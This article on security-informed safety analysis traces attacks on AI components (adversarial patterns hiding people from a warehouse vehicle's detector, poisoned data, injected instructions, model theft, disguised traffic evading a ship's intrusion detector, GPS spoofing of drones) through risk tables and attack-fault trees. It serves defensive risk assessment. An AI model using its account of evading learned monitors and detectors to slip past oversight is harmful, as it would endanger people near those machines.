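# Tracing cyberattacks on AI components to safety hazards: chains of threat, vulnerability, attack, consequence and countermeasure

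## The five links and how they connect an attack to a hazard

Many machines that can hurt people now contain an AI component, a part that learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Examples include an object detector in a car and a language model that commands a robot. An attacker who manipulates the component may change what the machine does. Whether that change endangers anyone depends on the rest of the machine and where it operates. Security specialists and safety engineers have tended to study attacks and hazards separately. One way to join their work is to describe each case as a chain of five links: threat, vulnerability, attack, consequence and countermeasure.

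The five-part phrase comes from *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection* (2023) by Illiashenko and colleagues, a study of drones, unmanned ships and satellites. They use it in discussing security-informed safety, in which analysts judge a system's safety by what cyber intrusions would do to its physical functions. They argue that designers of autonomous transport put safety and reliability first and usually add cybersecurity later, although attackers are now more likely to exploit a vulnerability than hardware is to fail. They give no failure statistics for that comparison, so it is more a premise than a finding. The chain is useful without that premise, because even a rare attack deserves analysis if it can affect the brakes.

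### A warehouse vehicle

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A driverless vehicle pulls pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Its camera feeds a person detector, a neural network trained on labelled photographs to mark people in an image. When the detector marks a person ahead, the control software applies the brakes.

A threat is a person, group or circumstance that could cause an attack. In the warehouse, it is a technician who lost a maintenance contract, holds a grudge and still has a working badge. A vulnerability is a weakness in a component or procedure that an attack can use. In the warehouse, certain printed patterns upset the detector, and nobody cancels old badges. The attack is the deliberate act that uses the vulnerability. The technician walks in and hangs a printed pattern in an aisle, and the detector stops marking people who stand near it. The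 consequence is the result of the attack. Here, the detector's output is wrong, and the vehicle keeps its speed with a person ahead. A countermeasure is anything that makes the attack less likely to succeed or its consequence less severe, such as cancelling the badge or adding a laser scanner that cuts the motor whenever any object comes too close.

The attack depends on the badge, which has nothing to do with AI, so an analyst who examined only the neural network would miss half of the technician's route. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) separates conventional hardware and software vulnerabilities from AI-based ones but warns that the two often connect. For example, a conventional flaw that lets an intruder insert code may also let the intruder alter a model's input.

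### Hazard, harm, safety and security

A vehicle that does not brake has not yet injured anyone, and the usual terms for the remaining steps come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. That definition also covers a chemical or a live wire. A narrower one works better for tracing attacks: a hazard is a state of the system that, in some surroundings, can lead to harm. A moving vehicle that will not brake for people is in such a state. Exposure begins when a worker steps into the aisle, which creates what ISO/IEC call a hazardous situation. Harm follows only if the vehicle then strikes the worker.

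Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends in turn on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose that the vehicle makes 200 trips through the aisle in a shift and meets a person on one trip in 50. With the pattern on the wall, the detector misses half of these people. The laser scanner fails to stop the vehicle once in 1,000 such cases, and half of the workers jump clear. The expected number of collisions per shift is then:

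200 × 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 0.001

That is one collision in 1,000 shifts. If the detector misses only one person in 100 when there is no attack, the same calculation gives one collision in 50,000 shifts, so the attack makes a collision 50 times as likely. Without the scanner, the attack would still make a collision 50 times as likely, but the vehicle under attack would hit somebody about once a shift. The calculation assumes that the scanner fails independently of the attack. If the technician's badge also opens the cabinet with the scanner's settings, the figure of one in 1,000 can't be relied on.

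Safety, for ISO/IEC, is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. A safe vehicle may therefore still carry some risk. Security concerns digital assets such as data, software and computing services. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, applied the three traditional goals of IT security to neural networks and similar systems:

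- confidentiality, which fails when an attacker recovers the training data of a medical model;
- integrity, which fails when an attacker makes the system produce specific wrong outputs;
- availability, which fails when an attacker makes a spam filter block legitimate messages.

The categories overlap, as Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge, because many attacks on an AI system's availability work by spoiling its outputs on a large scale. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keeps the three goals under slightly different names. For generative AI it adds misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on how a system may be used.

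### Why the consequence needs two parts

A security effect is a loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability or control of a digital asset. A safety effect is a change in the system's physical behaviour that can injure people or damage property or the environment. The consequence link must include both effects, because an analyst cannot infer one from the other. If the technician copies the detector's parameters, the company loses a valuable secret, but the vehicle drives as before. Hanging up the pattern causes only a few wrong outputs, yet somebody may die as a result. An analyst who rated only the security effect might well rank the theft as the more serious attack.

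Illiashenko and colleagues met this problem in an older table method for analysing intrusions, which has a single column for effects, and they divided the column in two. They had reason to, since they found that none of the papers they reviewed on AI-powered attacks against autonomous transport paid due attention to safety.

The division also shows that a wrong output is not necessarily a hazard. When the detector misses a person, its output has lost integrity, but whether this creates a hazard depends on the vehicle and its surroundings. If the vehicle is in its charging bay, or a fence separates the person from the aisle, the miss creates no hazard. The opposite error, a report of a person where there is none, makes the vehicle stop. In a warehouse this usually causes only a delay, whereas a drone that cut its motors on a false report would fall. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, says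 of risk analysis in general that incorrect information harms nobody directly but can be part of a chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Tests on STOP-sign recognition also suggest that an error in the detector may never affect the car's behaviour.

A hazard can also arise when every output of the AI component is correct. If an intruder shortens the braking distance set in the control software, the detector still detects a person in the vehicle's path, but the vehicle brakes too late and hits them.

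### The main kinds of attack on an AI component

Five kinds of attack matter most for the chain, and each is most informative about a particular link.

- Manipulated inputs are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output, as with the printed pattern, and they inform the attack link, since the act and the error occur together during operation.
- Poisoned training data are examples that an attacker inserts or changes before the model learns from them, and they inform the vulnerability link, because they can plant a weakness that lies unused until a particular trigger appears.
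- Injected instructions are commands that an attacker hides in material a language model will process, such as a web page or an email, and they too inform the vulnerability link, because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel.
- Model theft is the extraction of a model's parameters or the imitation of its behaviour through repeated queries, and it informs the threat link, because a thief with a copy can prepare later attacks on it in private.
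- Denial of service keeps users or other programs from getting timely outputs, and it informs the consequence link, where the analyst must ask what the machine does when an answer comes late or not at all.

The last question can have a simple numerical answer. Some attacks force a model to do far more computation than usual and so delay its output. If the warehouse vehicle moves at two metres per second, a half-second delay adds a metre to its stopping distance.

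Vassilev and colleagues also list the capabilities an attacker needs, including control over the training data, control over the deployed model's inputs, and permission to query the model. The list is useful for checking the threat link. The technician can change what the camera records but cannot touch the training photographs, so a chain that joins this threat to poisoned data is wrong from the start. A worker at the firm that labels the photographs could poison them, but to use a hidden trigger, that worker would also need someone to display it in the aisle.

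This literature categorizes attacker goals in terms of outputs, access and secrets, but does not identify the safety effects. The same integrity violation may be trivial in a photo album and deadly in a vehicle, so the analyst has to work out the physical effects for each machine.

The countermeasure link also calls for caution. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences against attacks on AI as empirical and limited, and they report that one research team got past 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each one. This supports the order in which ISO/IEC rank ways of reducing risk: first inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, and last information for users. In the warehouse, a separate walkway behind a wall would protect people however badly the detector performed, so it would come before the scanner, as would a lower top speed. A warning sign would come last.

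### AI as target, tool and protection

So far the AI component has been the target. AI can also be the attacker's tool, as when a language model writes a deceptive email, or the protection, as when a learned monitor looks for unusual network traffic. The phrase "AI cyberattack" may therefore mean either an attack on AI or an attack that uses AI, and the two lead to different chains. Veprytska, Kharchenko and Illiashenko (2025), in *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, separate these roles by classifying the attack, the protection and the target each as traditional or AI-based, which gives eight combinations. The warehouse cases in the last column are illustrations.

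| Scenario | Attack | Protection | Target | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traditional | Traditional | Traditional | A thief uses a stolen password on the stock database; a fixed rule blocks logins at night |
| 2 | Traditional | AI | Traditional | The same theft; a learned monitor flags the unusual login |
| 3 | AI | Traditional | Traditional | A language model writes an email to obtain the password; a blacklist stops the sender |
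| 4 | AI | AI | Traditional | The same email; a learned filter recognises it |
| 5 | Traditional | Traditional | AI | An intruder swaps training photographs by hand; a file check reveals the change |
| 6 | Traditional | AI | AI | The same swap; a learned filter picks out the odd photographs |
| 7 | AI | Traditional | AI | An AI tool designs a pattern that hides people from the detector; a fixed rule rejects implausible changes between images |
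| 8 | AI | AI | AI | The same pattern; a second neural network recognises the manipulation |

Scenarios five to eight, the main concern here, are attacks on AI components. Scenario four also matters because the cases of the ship's control centre and the drone start there, with a learned intrusion detector as the defence. These cases easily become attacks on AI, because an attacker may try to stop the detector from noticing the intrusion. Illiashenko and colleagues therefore ask analysts to examine protective AI for its own vulnerabilities. They add that its failures can themselves put a vehicle in a dangerous state.

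Veprytska and colleagues define protection in terms of computer systems and data, so their scheme has no obvious place for the laser scanner or the walkway. This is a gap for safety, because both are countermeasures in the chain and may do more to protect the warehouse workers than any digital defence.

### Other names, and two questions for every case

Other traditions name and divide these links differently. ISO/IEC uses the term "risk reduction measures" for what security analysts call countermeasures. A "kill chain" lists the attacker's steps in order, such as reconnaissance and delivery, and nearly all of them fall within the attack link. The meaning of "threat" also varies. For phishing, Veprytska and colleagues list the deceptive emails and phone calls as the threat, while others would name the people behind them.

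Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start from assets, which are things an attacker wants to read or change, and identify eight types in AI systems, including inputs, datasets and model parameters. They ask what capability an attacker could gain over each asset, then follow the dependencies from one asset to the next. The capability typically weakens along the way. For example, an attacker who can change a training dataset at will can only influence the resulting model. The five-link chain also has to allow for the attacker's capability weakening between a wrong output and the vehicle's movement.

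Whatever terms analysts use, we can ask how they built the chain and what evidence supports each link. The warehouse chain works forward from a grudge to a collision, but it is invented, so no evidence supports its links. With a real vehicle, badge records could show whether former contractors still get into the warehouse, and tests on photographs could show whether the pattern hides people from the detector. To learn whether the vehicle would then fail to brake, testers would have to drive it, or a faithful simulation of it, towards a dummy in the aisle.

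## An autonomous ship's control centre: building the chain as a table

A cargo ship can sail without a crew if people on land watch over it. *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* (2023), from iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, covers ships of this kind. The ship plots its own route, avoids other vessels and requests human help only in situations beyond its design. However, it cannot detect when its automation is failing and hand back control, so people have to keep checking for problems from a shore control centre. They use screens and controls called the human-machine interface. An intruder who takes over this interface may be able to command the ship.

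Illiashenko and colleagues chose this interface as their maritime case. They write each five-link chain as one row of a table, then rate the row's criticality by combining the probability and severity of the consequence. With this format, an analyst has to answer the same questions about every attack, and a reader can see which answers are vague or missing.

### From broken parts to intruders

The table derives from failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which engineers use to find out how a product could fail before it does. The analyst divides the system into components and works out how each could fail and what would follow. Each way of failing, called a failure mode, gets a row. The analyst rates its severity, frequency and chance of being detected, then combines the ratings into a risk priority number to decide which failures to deal with first. On a ship, one row might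 describe a radio receiver whose power supply wears out, so that commands from the shore no longer arrive.

An intruder who jams the signal causes the same loss of contact as a component failure, but no component has failed. Intrusion modes, effects and criticality analysis (IMECA) therefore replaces the failure mode with a threat, a vulnerability and an attack. To find the vulnerabilities, analysts compare the system described in the requirements with the actual system and enter each discrepancy as a row. IMECA has no rating for detectability, which is a drawback when the attacker's main aim is to go unnoticed.

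An organisation could carry out both analyses, but Illiashenko and colleagues consider this too costly for most. Their version, SISMECA, puts "security-informed safety" in front of IMECA. It keeps only the attacks that affect safety, and its table is the one with the divided effects column.

| Technique | Starting point | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| FMECA | A component fails | Failure mode, effect, severity, probability, detectability, risk priority number, countermeasures |
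| IMECA | An attacker uses a vulnerability | Threat, vulnerability, attack, effect, probability, severity, criticality; in later versions also recovery, countermeasures and the actors responsible for them |
| SISMECA | An attack affects safety | The extended IMECA columns, with separate security and safety effects, and the criticality after countermeasures |

SISMECA does not cover ordinary breakdowns, so a complete safety analysis of the ship also needs FMECA for failures such as a worn-out receiver. Illiashenko and colleagues call the combination SafMECA.

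### Where security-informed safety comes from

Illiashenko and colleagues take the phrase from *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013). That paper describes safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. Its method is the safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports claims about a system. For a device such as a medical infusion pump, the top claim might be that it delivers its service properly, now and in the future.

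When Bloomfield and colleagues added security to such a case, the hazards stayed the same, but the judgement of how likely a hazard was to lead to an accident could change, because the analyst now had to consider that someone might want an accident. The claim about the future also became harder to support, since attackers improve while the equipment ages. They also warned that an attack can undermine safety barriers that engineers had treated as independent, much as the warehouse technician's badge might open the cabinet with the scanner's settings.

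Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three ways to justify that a system is safe: showing that it behaves as claimed, that it complies with standards, and that its vulnerabilities cause no problem. SISMECA addresses only the third. A shipping company that filled in every row of the table would still need evidence that the ship behaves as claimed and complies with standards.

British institutions later took up the idea. In 2018 the standards body BSI published a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. The University of York cites both the code and the 2013 paper in guidance that covers a vehicle with machine-learning components. According to the guidance, an attacker could also send false data to the vehicle's ordinary planning software and make the vehicle brake in the middle of a junction. In *Security-informed safety*, the UK's National Protective Security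 Authority (NPSA) considers a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it leaves out security. But in *Security Informed Safety* (2025), the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) reported that there was still little guidance on how to structure a joint argument for safety and security.

### The formulas and the procedure

In its basic form, IMECA calculates criticality from two ratings:

CRT = PRE × SVE

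CRT is the criticality. PRE is the probability that the attack succeeds and has the listed effect, and SVE is the severity of that effect. The extended version adds a third factor:

CRT = PRE × SVE × REC

REC rates how hard the system is to restore after the attack. A low value means recovery is quick and cheap, so it should lower the criticality.

In the ship case all of these are low, medium or high (L, M or H), and nobody can literally multiply two letters. The analyst looks up the result in a grid, with probability along one side and severity along the other. Four cells of the grid matter for the ship:

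- M × H gives high criticality.
- L × H gives medium criticality.
- M × M gives medium criticality.
- L × M gives low criticality.

The analyst would get the same results by scoring the letters 1, 2 and 3, multiplying the scores, and calling a product of 6 or more high, 3 or 4 medium, and 1 or 2 low. These scores only help in reading the grid, since a rank is not a measured quantity. Illiashenko and colleagues colour the cells green, yellow and red, with red for high or unacceptable risk. Adding recovery as a third dimension turns the grid into a cube.

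The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect accounts of possible attacks, called stories, from experience in the field, and split each into sub-stories.
2. Fill in a row for each sub-story and place it in the grid.
3. Read the risk from the grid or cube.
4. List countermeasures and decide which actor is responsible for each.
5. Set criteria for choosing among the countermeasures.
6. Choose, and verify that the remaining risk is acceptable.

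The ship case is complete as far as the third step. Illiashenko and colleagues assign results to four actors but do not describe what each would do or set criteria for choosing. They leave methods for comparing countermeasures to future research.

### Six attacks on the interface

The ship's story has six sub-stories, one for each type of threat. In spoofing, the attacker pretends to be somebody else, such as an authorised operator. Tampering means altering data, and information disclosure means leaking it. Denial of service makes the interface unavailable. Elevation of privilege gives an intruder an administrator's rights. Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something, for example because the logs are unreliable.

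In the table below, each pair of criticality ratings gives the result without recovery first and with recovery second.

| Attack | Effect | PRE | SVE | REC | CRT at the start | CRT after measures by developer, regulator or user | CRT after measures by operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Access to the system and critical information | M | H | M | H / M | M / M | H / H |
| Tampering | Control and monitoring of the ship from the shore | M | H | M | H / M | M / M | H / M |
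| Information disclosure | Damage related to navigation and management | M | H | M | H / M | M / M | H / H |
| Denial of service | Ship without control and invisible to the shore centre | M | H | M | H / M | M / M | H / M |
| Elevation of privilege | Access to sensitive data about the ship, customers and passengers | M | H | M | H / M | M / M | H / M |
| Repudiation | Distorted data in the logs | L | M | M | L / L | L / L | L / L |

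All six rows list the same threat, "activities of hacker centres", and the same vulnerability, weaknesses of the human-machine interface. These entries are too general to be of much use. A shared password and an unpatched program are both interface weaknesses, but they need different remedies. Defending against a former employee would also take different measures from defending against a state-backed group.

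The ship table is probably based on a desk study rather than on incidents at sea. Illiashenko and colleagues write that "experience with using an autonomous ship" revealed the attacks, but their descriptions match those in *Cyber-attacks against the autonomous ship* (Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos, 2019) almost word for word, and the ratings for the interface also match. The 2019 paper applied STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of its six attack types, to a generic ship design because detailed designs did not yet exist.

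Kavallieratos and colleagues published their rating criteria, which show what each letter stands for. An attack has high impact if it could cost lives, leak personal information or cause economic damage, so a leak of passenger data and a hijacked ship can both have an H for severity. High exposure to the internet is a reason to rate an attack very likely, and a need for administrator rights is a reason to rate it rare. Yet they describe the interface as highly exposed and rate spoofing as only moderately likely. They also rate elevation of privilege as moderately likely, although that entry describes an attacker who has administrator rights. Someone else could apply the same criteria and arrive at different ratings.

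Kavallieratos and colleagues also rated the shore control centre as a whole, and some of its risks are surprisingly lower than those of the interface inside it. Information disclosure, tampering and elevation of privilege are all high risks for the interface, but for the centre the first is low and the other two are medium. They conclude that a system inherits the vulnerabilities of its parts, so the centre's ratings should probably be higher.

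### Why the operator appears to make no difference

For the first five attacks, measures by the developer, the regulator or the user lower the probability from medium to low, which reduces criticality without recovery from high to medium. Measures by the operator leave the probability at medium and the criticality at high. Illiashenko and colleagues conclude that the operator's efforts cannot reduce the risk in this case.

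That would be strange for a ship that depends on people noticing when something is wrong. The likely explanation is the heading of the countermeasure columns, which limits them to AI-based countermeasures and how far these lower the probability of an attack. A developer can build an intrusion detector, and a regulator can require one. An operator often acts after an attack has begun, for example by noticing an odd change of course, closing the intruder's session and taking control through a backup link. These actions make the consequence less severe or the repair quicker, but they don't make the attack less probable, so the columns leave them out.

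If well-drilled operators could reduce the severity from high to medium, the rating would be M × M, which is medium, the same as the other three actors achieve. An owner who accepted the printed table without question might spend nothing on training operators, although iTrust recommend training alongside technical defences.

The heading doesn't fully explain the ratings. Illiashenko and colleagues never specify the measures behind them, so it is unclear why a user could make an attack less probable when an operator could not. It is also unclear who the user of a crewless cargo ship is, though elsewhere they list customers as the fourth kind of actor. They reach the same conclusion about the operator in their drone and satellite cases, which suggests that it comes more from their method than from anything about ships.

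The other three actors also succeed only when recovery is left out. With recovery included, the criticality of the first five attacks is medium both before and after the countermeasures. The table gives the reduced probability as low without recovery and medium with it, and Illiashenko and colleagues do not explain why being able to repair the system should make an attack more probable. A real improvement could also be too small to show on a three-level scale.

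### From a false login to a dangerous command

The six rows so far have a single column for effects, as in IMECA. For the safety analysis, Illiashenko and colleagues divide the effect of spoofing into a security effect, which is access to the system and to critical information, and a safety effect, which is that the intruder can issue malicious commands.

With the extra column, the analyst has to consider what an attacker could do with the access. But the answer is incomplete, because a command is still a digital event. Safety is affected only when the ship carries out the command and leaves its safe course, and the hazard then depends on the water ahead. Kavallieratos and colleagues come closer to describing this effect when they note that someone with stolen credentials for the navigation system could change the ship's course.

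The other attacks need the same treatment. Denial of service may need a safety row even more than spoofing does, since its listed effect is already a ship that nobody controls. In their assessment of the whole shore centre, Kavallieratos and colleagues warn that an intruder with elevated privileges could control the entire ship. But the table mentions only access to data for elevation of privilege, so a reader might leave it out of a safety analysis.

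Illiashenko and colleagues then compare three kinds of countermeasure, all taken by the developer. Security measures protect the information technology (the networks, servers and software that handle data). Safety measures extend to the operational technology (the sensors, controllers and actuators that run the ship). The third kind combines both. They give no examples for this row, but a second sign-in step for steering commands would be a security measure, and a limit in the ship's own controller that rejects any course through shallow water would be a safety measure.

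| Countermeasures against spoofing | Rating in the text | Entry in the printed table |
|---|---|---|
| None | M × H, high | M for probability, H for severity |
| Security only | L × H, medium | M/H |
| Safety only | M × M, medium | M/M |
| Both | L × M, low | L/M |

The extra sign-in makes a successful attack less likely, but it doesn't protect a ship that has already received a bad command. The limit in the controller reduces the danger from such a command without making an intrusion less likely. Either measure alone therefore gives a medium rating, and only the two together bring it to low. The limit keeps its M for severity only if an intruder can't disable it. If the shore interface can switch it off, one stolen login defeats both measures.

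SISMECA separates security effects from safety effects but rates them together. One severity rating covers both the leaked information and the misdirected ship, and one probability rating covers both the break-in and the ship obeying the intruder's command. Separate ratings would be clearer, because an intruder could well get into the interface but fail to steer the ship, making the safety effect less probable than the security effect.

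### Errors that a consistency check catches

The text and the printed table are inconsistent about security measures used alone. According to the text, these measures lower the probability, which gives L × H. The table has M/H, the same as with no countermeasures, which would mean the security measures are useless.

The other entries help to decide which version is right. The probability remains medium with safety measures alone and is low with both kinds, so the security measures must lower it, unless the two kinds have a joint effect that neither has alone. The text also describes the result as a medium risk, which fits L × H but not M × H, which would be high. M/H is therefore most likely a misprint, but a company that copied only the table into its own risk file could reject a useful countermeasure.

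Similar comparisons turn up more problems in the same set of tables:

- The story describes five attacks on the interface, while the table has six. Repudiation appears only in the table.
- Recovery from spoofing has an M in the IMECA table and an L in the SISMECA table. The L means easier recovery, yet the criticality with recovery goes up from medium to high.
- For spoofing and information disclosure, criticality with recovery rises from medium to high after the operator's measures, although nothing suggests that these measures do damage.
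- The ratings M, H and M for probability, severity and recovery give medium criticality on the ship but high criticality for a data manipulation attack in the satellite case.

Finding these errors takes no knowledge of ships or hacking. A reviewer or a short program only has to check that equal inputs give equal results, that no countermeasure makes matters worse without a stated reason, and that the text matches the table.

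Checking that the text and table agree does not show whether a rating is correct. If both had L × H, the low probability would still be an expert's judgement, not based on measurement. Illiashenko and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may interpret or weigh the same risk factors differently. To test the ratings, a security team could try to break into a copy of the interface with and without the countermeasures. Trainers could then send the resulting commands to a ship simulator and record how far the ship strays before an operator notices.

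### When the detector itself is the target

The intrusion detector in the ship case uses a recurrent neural network, a model for sequential data, to sort network traffic into normal activity and kinds of attack. Its developer planned to train and test it on one of two public datasets: NSL-KDD, an improved version of a 1999 competition dataset, or CICIDS, which is newer and covers more recent attacks. A ship's owner could learn little from a good score on either about how the detector handles traffic from a particular control centre. Illiashenko and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and report no detection rate for the ship, so the reduction in probability from medium to low is an assumption about what the detector can do.

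That analysis is from 2023, and later work has used the same kind of table for attacks on AI. A 2025 table by Veprytska and colleagues includes a row for model theft. They rated both likelihood and severity as medium, arguing that such theft takes time, expertise and computing power, and that nobody yet sold it as a service, as criminals do with phishing. An analyst would have to revise that likelihood as the tools became cheaper. The table's single column for effects lists stolen data and further attacks, but no physical result.

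The following row, including its ratings, is the author's own addition to the ship case.

| Column | The author's own row |
|---|---|
| Threat | A group that has stolen an operator's login and wants to remain unnoticed |
| Vulnerability | The detector mistakes some carefully altered hostile traffic for normal traffic |
| Attack | The group disguises its activity so that the detector raises no alarm |
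| Security effect | The detector's output loses integrity, and the intruder keeps control of the interface |
| Safety effect | The ship follows malicious commands for longer and moves further from its safe course |
| Probability, severity, recovery | M, H, H |
| Criticality | High, with or without recovery |
| Security measures | Fixed rules alongside the detector and a second sign-in for steering commands: L × H, medium |
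| Safety measures | Limits on course and speed that the shore interface cannot change: M × M, medium |
| Both | L × M, low |

Recovery has an H because the staff cannot start to repair something they have not noticed. FMECA's detectability rating would have captured this directly.

The new row also affects the old one. If the detector was the reason for lowering the probability of spoofing from medium to low, a successful disguise cancels that reduction. Spoofing then goes back to M × H with security measures alone and to M × M with both kinds of measure. The limits in the ship's controller still help, because they do not depend on anyone noticing the intruder. An analyst who rates each row separately could count on the detector in one row while assuming in another that it has failed.

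Training the detector on disguised traffic may make it harder to deceive, but Veprytska and colleagues note that this takes considerable time and computing power. Attackers can tailor an attack to a known defence, so testers would have to do the same, using traffic from the ship's own control centre.

An attacker could also provoke the opposite error by making a genuine operator's traffic look hostile. If the shore centre automatically closes any session that the detector flags, this could cut the connection just when the ship has asked for help. The ship would then be without control and invisible to the shore, the effect that the table lists for denial of service. The centre could have a person confirm the alarm before it closes a session, although this would give a real intruder more time. The designers could also decide in advance what the ship does when it loses contact, such as slowing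 down or holding its position where the traffic allows.

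## A surveillance drone: an attack in several steps, drawn as a tree

A drone, like a crewless ship, needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with the ground. Many drones switch to autopilot. In the aviation case by Illiashenko and colleagues, an attacker exploits this rule.

A company uses drones for aerial surveillance. An attacker first jams the radio link between a drone and its ground control station. The drone loses contact, although it is still within range, and switches to autopilot, so it now depends on GPS. The attacker then transmits counterfeit GPS signals (spoofing). Most navigation systems use the strongest signal, so a nearby transmitter can override the weaker signals from the satellites. The drone miscalculates its position and lands where the attacker wants. It has a safe return-home function but cannot start it without contact with the control station.

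### A learned detector and a learned route home

The developer's countermeasure has two AI components, an intrusion detector and a route planner. Their description matches the abstract of Arthur (2019), *Detecting Signal Spoofing and Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks*, almost word for word. The detector combines self-taught learning, which learns useful features from unlabelled data, with a support vector machine, which finds boundaries between classes. The planner is meant to guide the drone home after an attack. It is a Deep-Q Network, which learns by trial and error how good each possible move is.

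Arthur reported good detection results, but only in simulation, and they are now dated. Another early detector, *MAVIDS*, was trained on flight logs and ran on board, so it could work without the ground link. It achieved F1 scores of up to 90.57% for live spoofing and 94.3% for jamming; F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. More recently, *Multiclass Classification for Detection of GPS Spoofing and Jamming Attacks on UAVs* (2026) proposed a detector that distinguishes normal signals, jamming and three types of spoofing.

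*DeepSpoofNet*, another study of drone protection, reports that jamming is easy to recognise and spoofing is harder. In this attack the jamming comes first, so a drone that detected it could start treating its GPS as unreliable before the false signals arrived. The planner also needs a correct position, because even a perfect route based on a false one will lead to the wrong place.

### What the table leaves out

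Illiashenko and colleagues rate the drone story in the same way as the ship, with one row for each attack:

| Attack | Effect | Probability | Severity | Recovery | Criticality without / with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS spoofing | Attacker can force the drone to land in a chosen zone | M | H | H | H / H |
| GPS jamming | Loss of control of the drone | M | M | L | M / M |

The story describes one attack in two steps, but the table lists jamming and spoofing as two attacks with separate ratings and doesn't show that the spoofing depends on the jamming. If the developer installed a radio link that is harder to jam, the drone would stay under the operator's control more often, and the attacker would have fewer chances to spoof its GPS. But an analyst working row by row would lower the probability of jamming and leave spoofing at medium.

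The safety table covers only jamming, where the safety effect is damage caused by an uncontrolled drone. Illiashenko and colleagues leave out spoofing, although they rate it as more severe and more critical than jamming. Spoofing needs a safety row too, because an attacker who chooses where the drone lands could pick a busy road.

The name of the jamming row also doesn't match the story. The row is for GPS jamming, which blocks the satellite signals, but the jamming that matters in the story cuts the link to the ground station. A backup command link would help if that link were jammed, but it wouldn't restore GPS.

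The switch to autopilot is a safety response, and it creates the conditions for the next attack. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in industrial plants, where a diagnostic check after a fault may temporarily open a network connection. In their model of a simulated chemical plant, attack steps and faults alone could not lead to the critical failure. When they added the operators' safety responses, a planning program found a path to it, and they confirmed every step on a test bench. Likewise, an analyst who treats the drone's switch to autopilot as the end of the jamming attack could miss the spoofing.

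### Trees and their gates

A tree can show how the steps depend on each other. A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top, such as a crash, and branches down through its causes to basic events, such as a broken rotor. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962, and Boeing later developed it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). An attack tree has an attacker's goal at the top and branches down into the steps needed to achieve it. Analysts often give each step a cost or a probability, as *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) explains.

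An attack-fault tree contains both attack steps and accidental failures. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) reports that researchers proposed combining attack trees with fault trees after observing that security threats were causing harm in safety-critical systems.

Gates connect the events in a tree. Let p and q be the probabilities of two events, A and B. The formulas below assume that A and B are independent, meaning that whether one happens does not change the probability of the other.

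- An AND gate requires both events: P = p × q.
- An OR gate requires at least one of them: P = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q).
- An ordered AND gate requires both events, with A first: P = p × q × r, where r is the probability that A comes first if both happen.

If an attacker deliberately does A and then B, r is 1 and the order makes no difference to the result. If A and B are random failures with the same failure rate, r is one half. When A affects the chance of B, the independence assumption fails, and the analyst must replace q with the probability of B given that A has happened.

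OR gates can work differently in attack trees. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 14 ways of analysing safety and security together. It found that fault trees use the probability that at least one option occurs, as in the formula above, while attack trees use the highest probability among the options. With two options at 0.5 each, the fault tree gives 0.75 and the attack tree 0.5. The attack tree's figure makes sense for an attacker who can try only one option. The fault tree's method is better for the drone, because the link can fail by accident as well as through jamming.

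### The drone story as a tree

The top event in the tree below is the drone coming down outside its safe landing areas. This is a hazard, and whether it causes harm depends on who or what is underneath. All the numbers are invented probabilities for one flight on which somebody attempts the attack.

- **Drone comes down outside its safe landing areas (OR)**
  - **Attack succeeds (ordered AND)**
    - **Drone loses the ground link and switches to autopilot (OR)**
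      - Attacker jams the link: 0.6
      - Link fails by accident: 0.05
    - GPS receiver accepts the false signals: 0.5
    - **Protection fails (OR)**
      - Detector misses the false signals: 0.1
      - Route planner fails to bring the drone home: 0.2
  - Navigation hardware fails by accident: 0.001

The calculation starts at the bottom:

1. Loss of the link: 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.62
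2. Failure of the protection: 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28
3. Successful attack: 0.62 × 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.087
4. Top event: 1 − (1 − 0.087) × (1 − 0.001) = 0.088

The drone therefore comes down in the wrong place on about 9 of every 100 such flights. Accidental hardware failure adds almost nothing to this figure, because the calculation assumes an attacker is present. Hardware failure could matter more over a year in which attacks are rare.

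Suppose testers measured the detector's miss rate of 0.1 with ordinary false signals, but the attacker has since learned to produce signals that look normal to the detector. The detector now misses 8 out of 10 of these signals. The probability that the protection fails rises from 0.28 to 0.84, and the probability of the top event roughly triples, to 0.26.

The gates are the same as before, but the attacker now chooses the false signals to evade the detector, so the detector's failure is no longer independent of the attack. The 0.1 is still correct for ordinary signals, but the tree should use the probability that the detector misses signals chosen by this attacker.

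The tree also shows the benefit of a better radio link. If jamming succeeds with a probability of only 0.1, the top event becomes less likely with either version of the attacker:

| Probability of the top event | Detector misses 1 in 10 | Attacker has learned to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio link | 0.088 | 0.261 |
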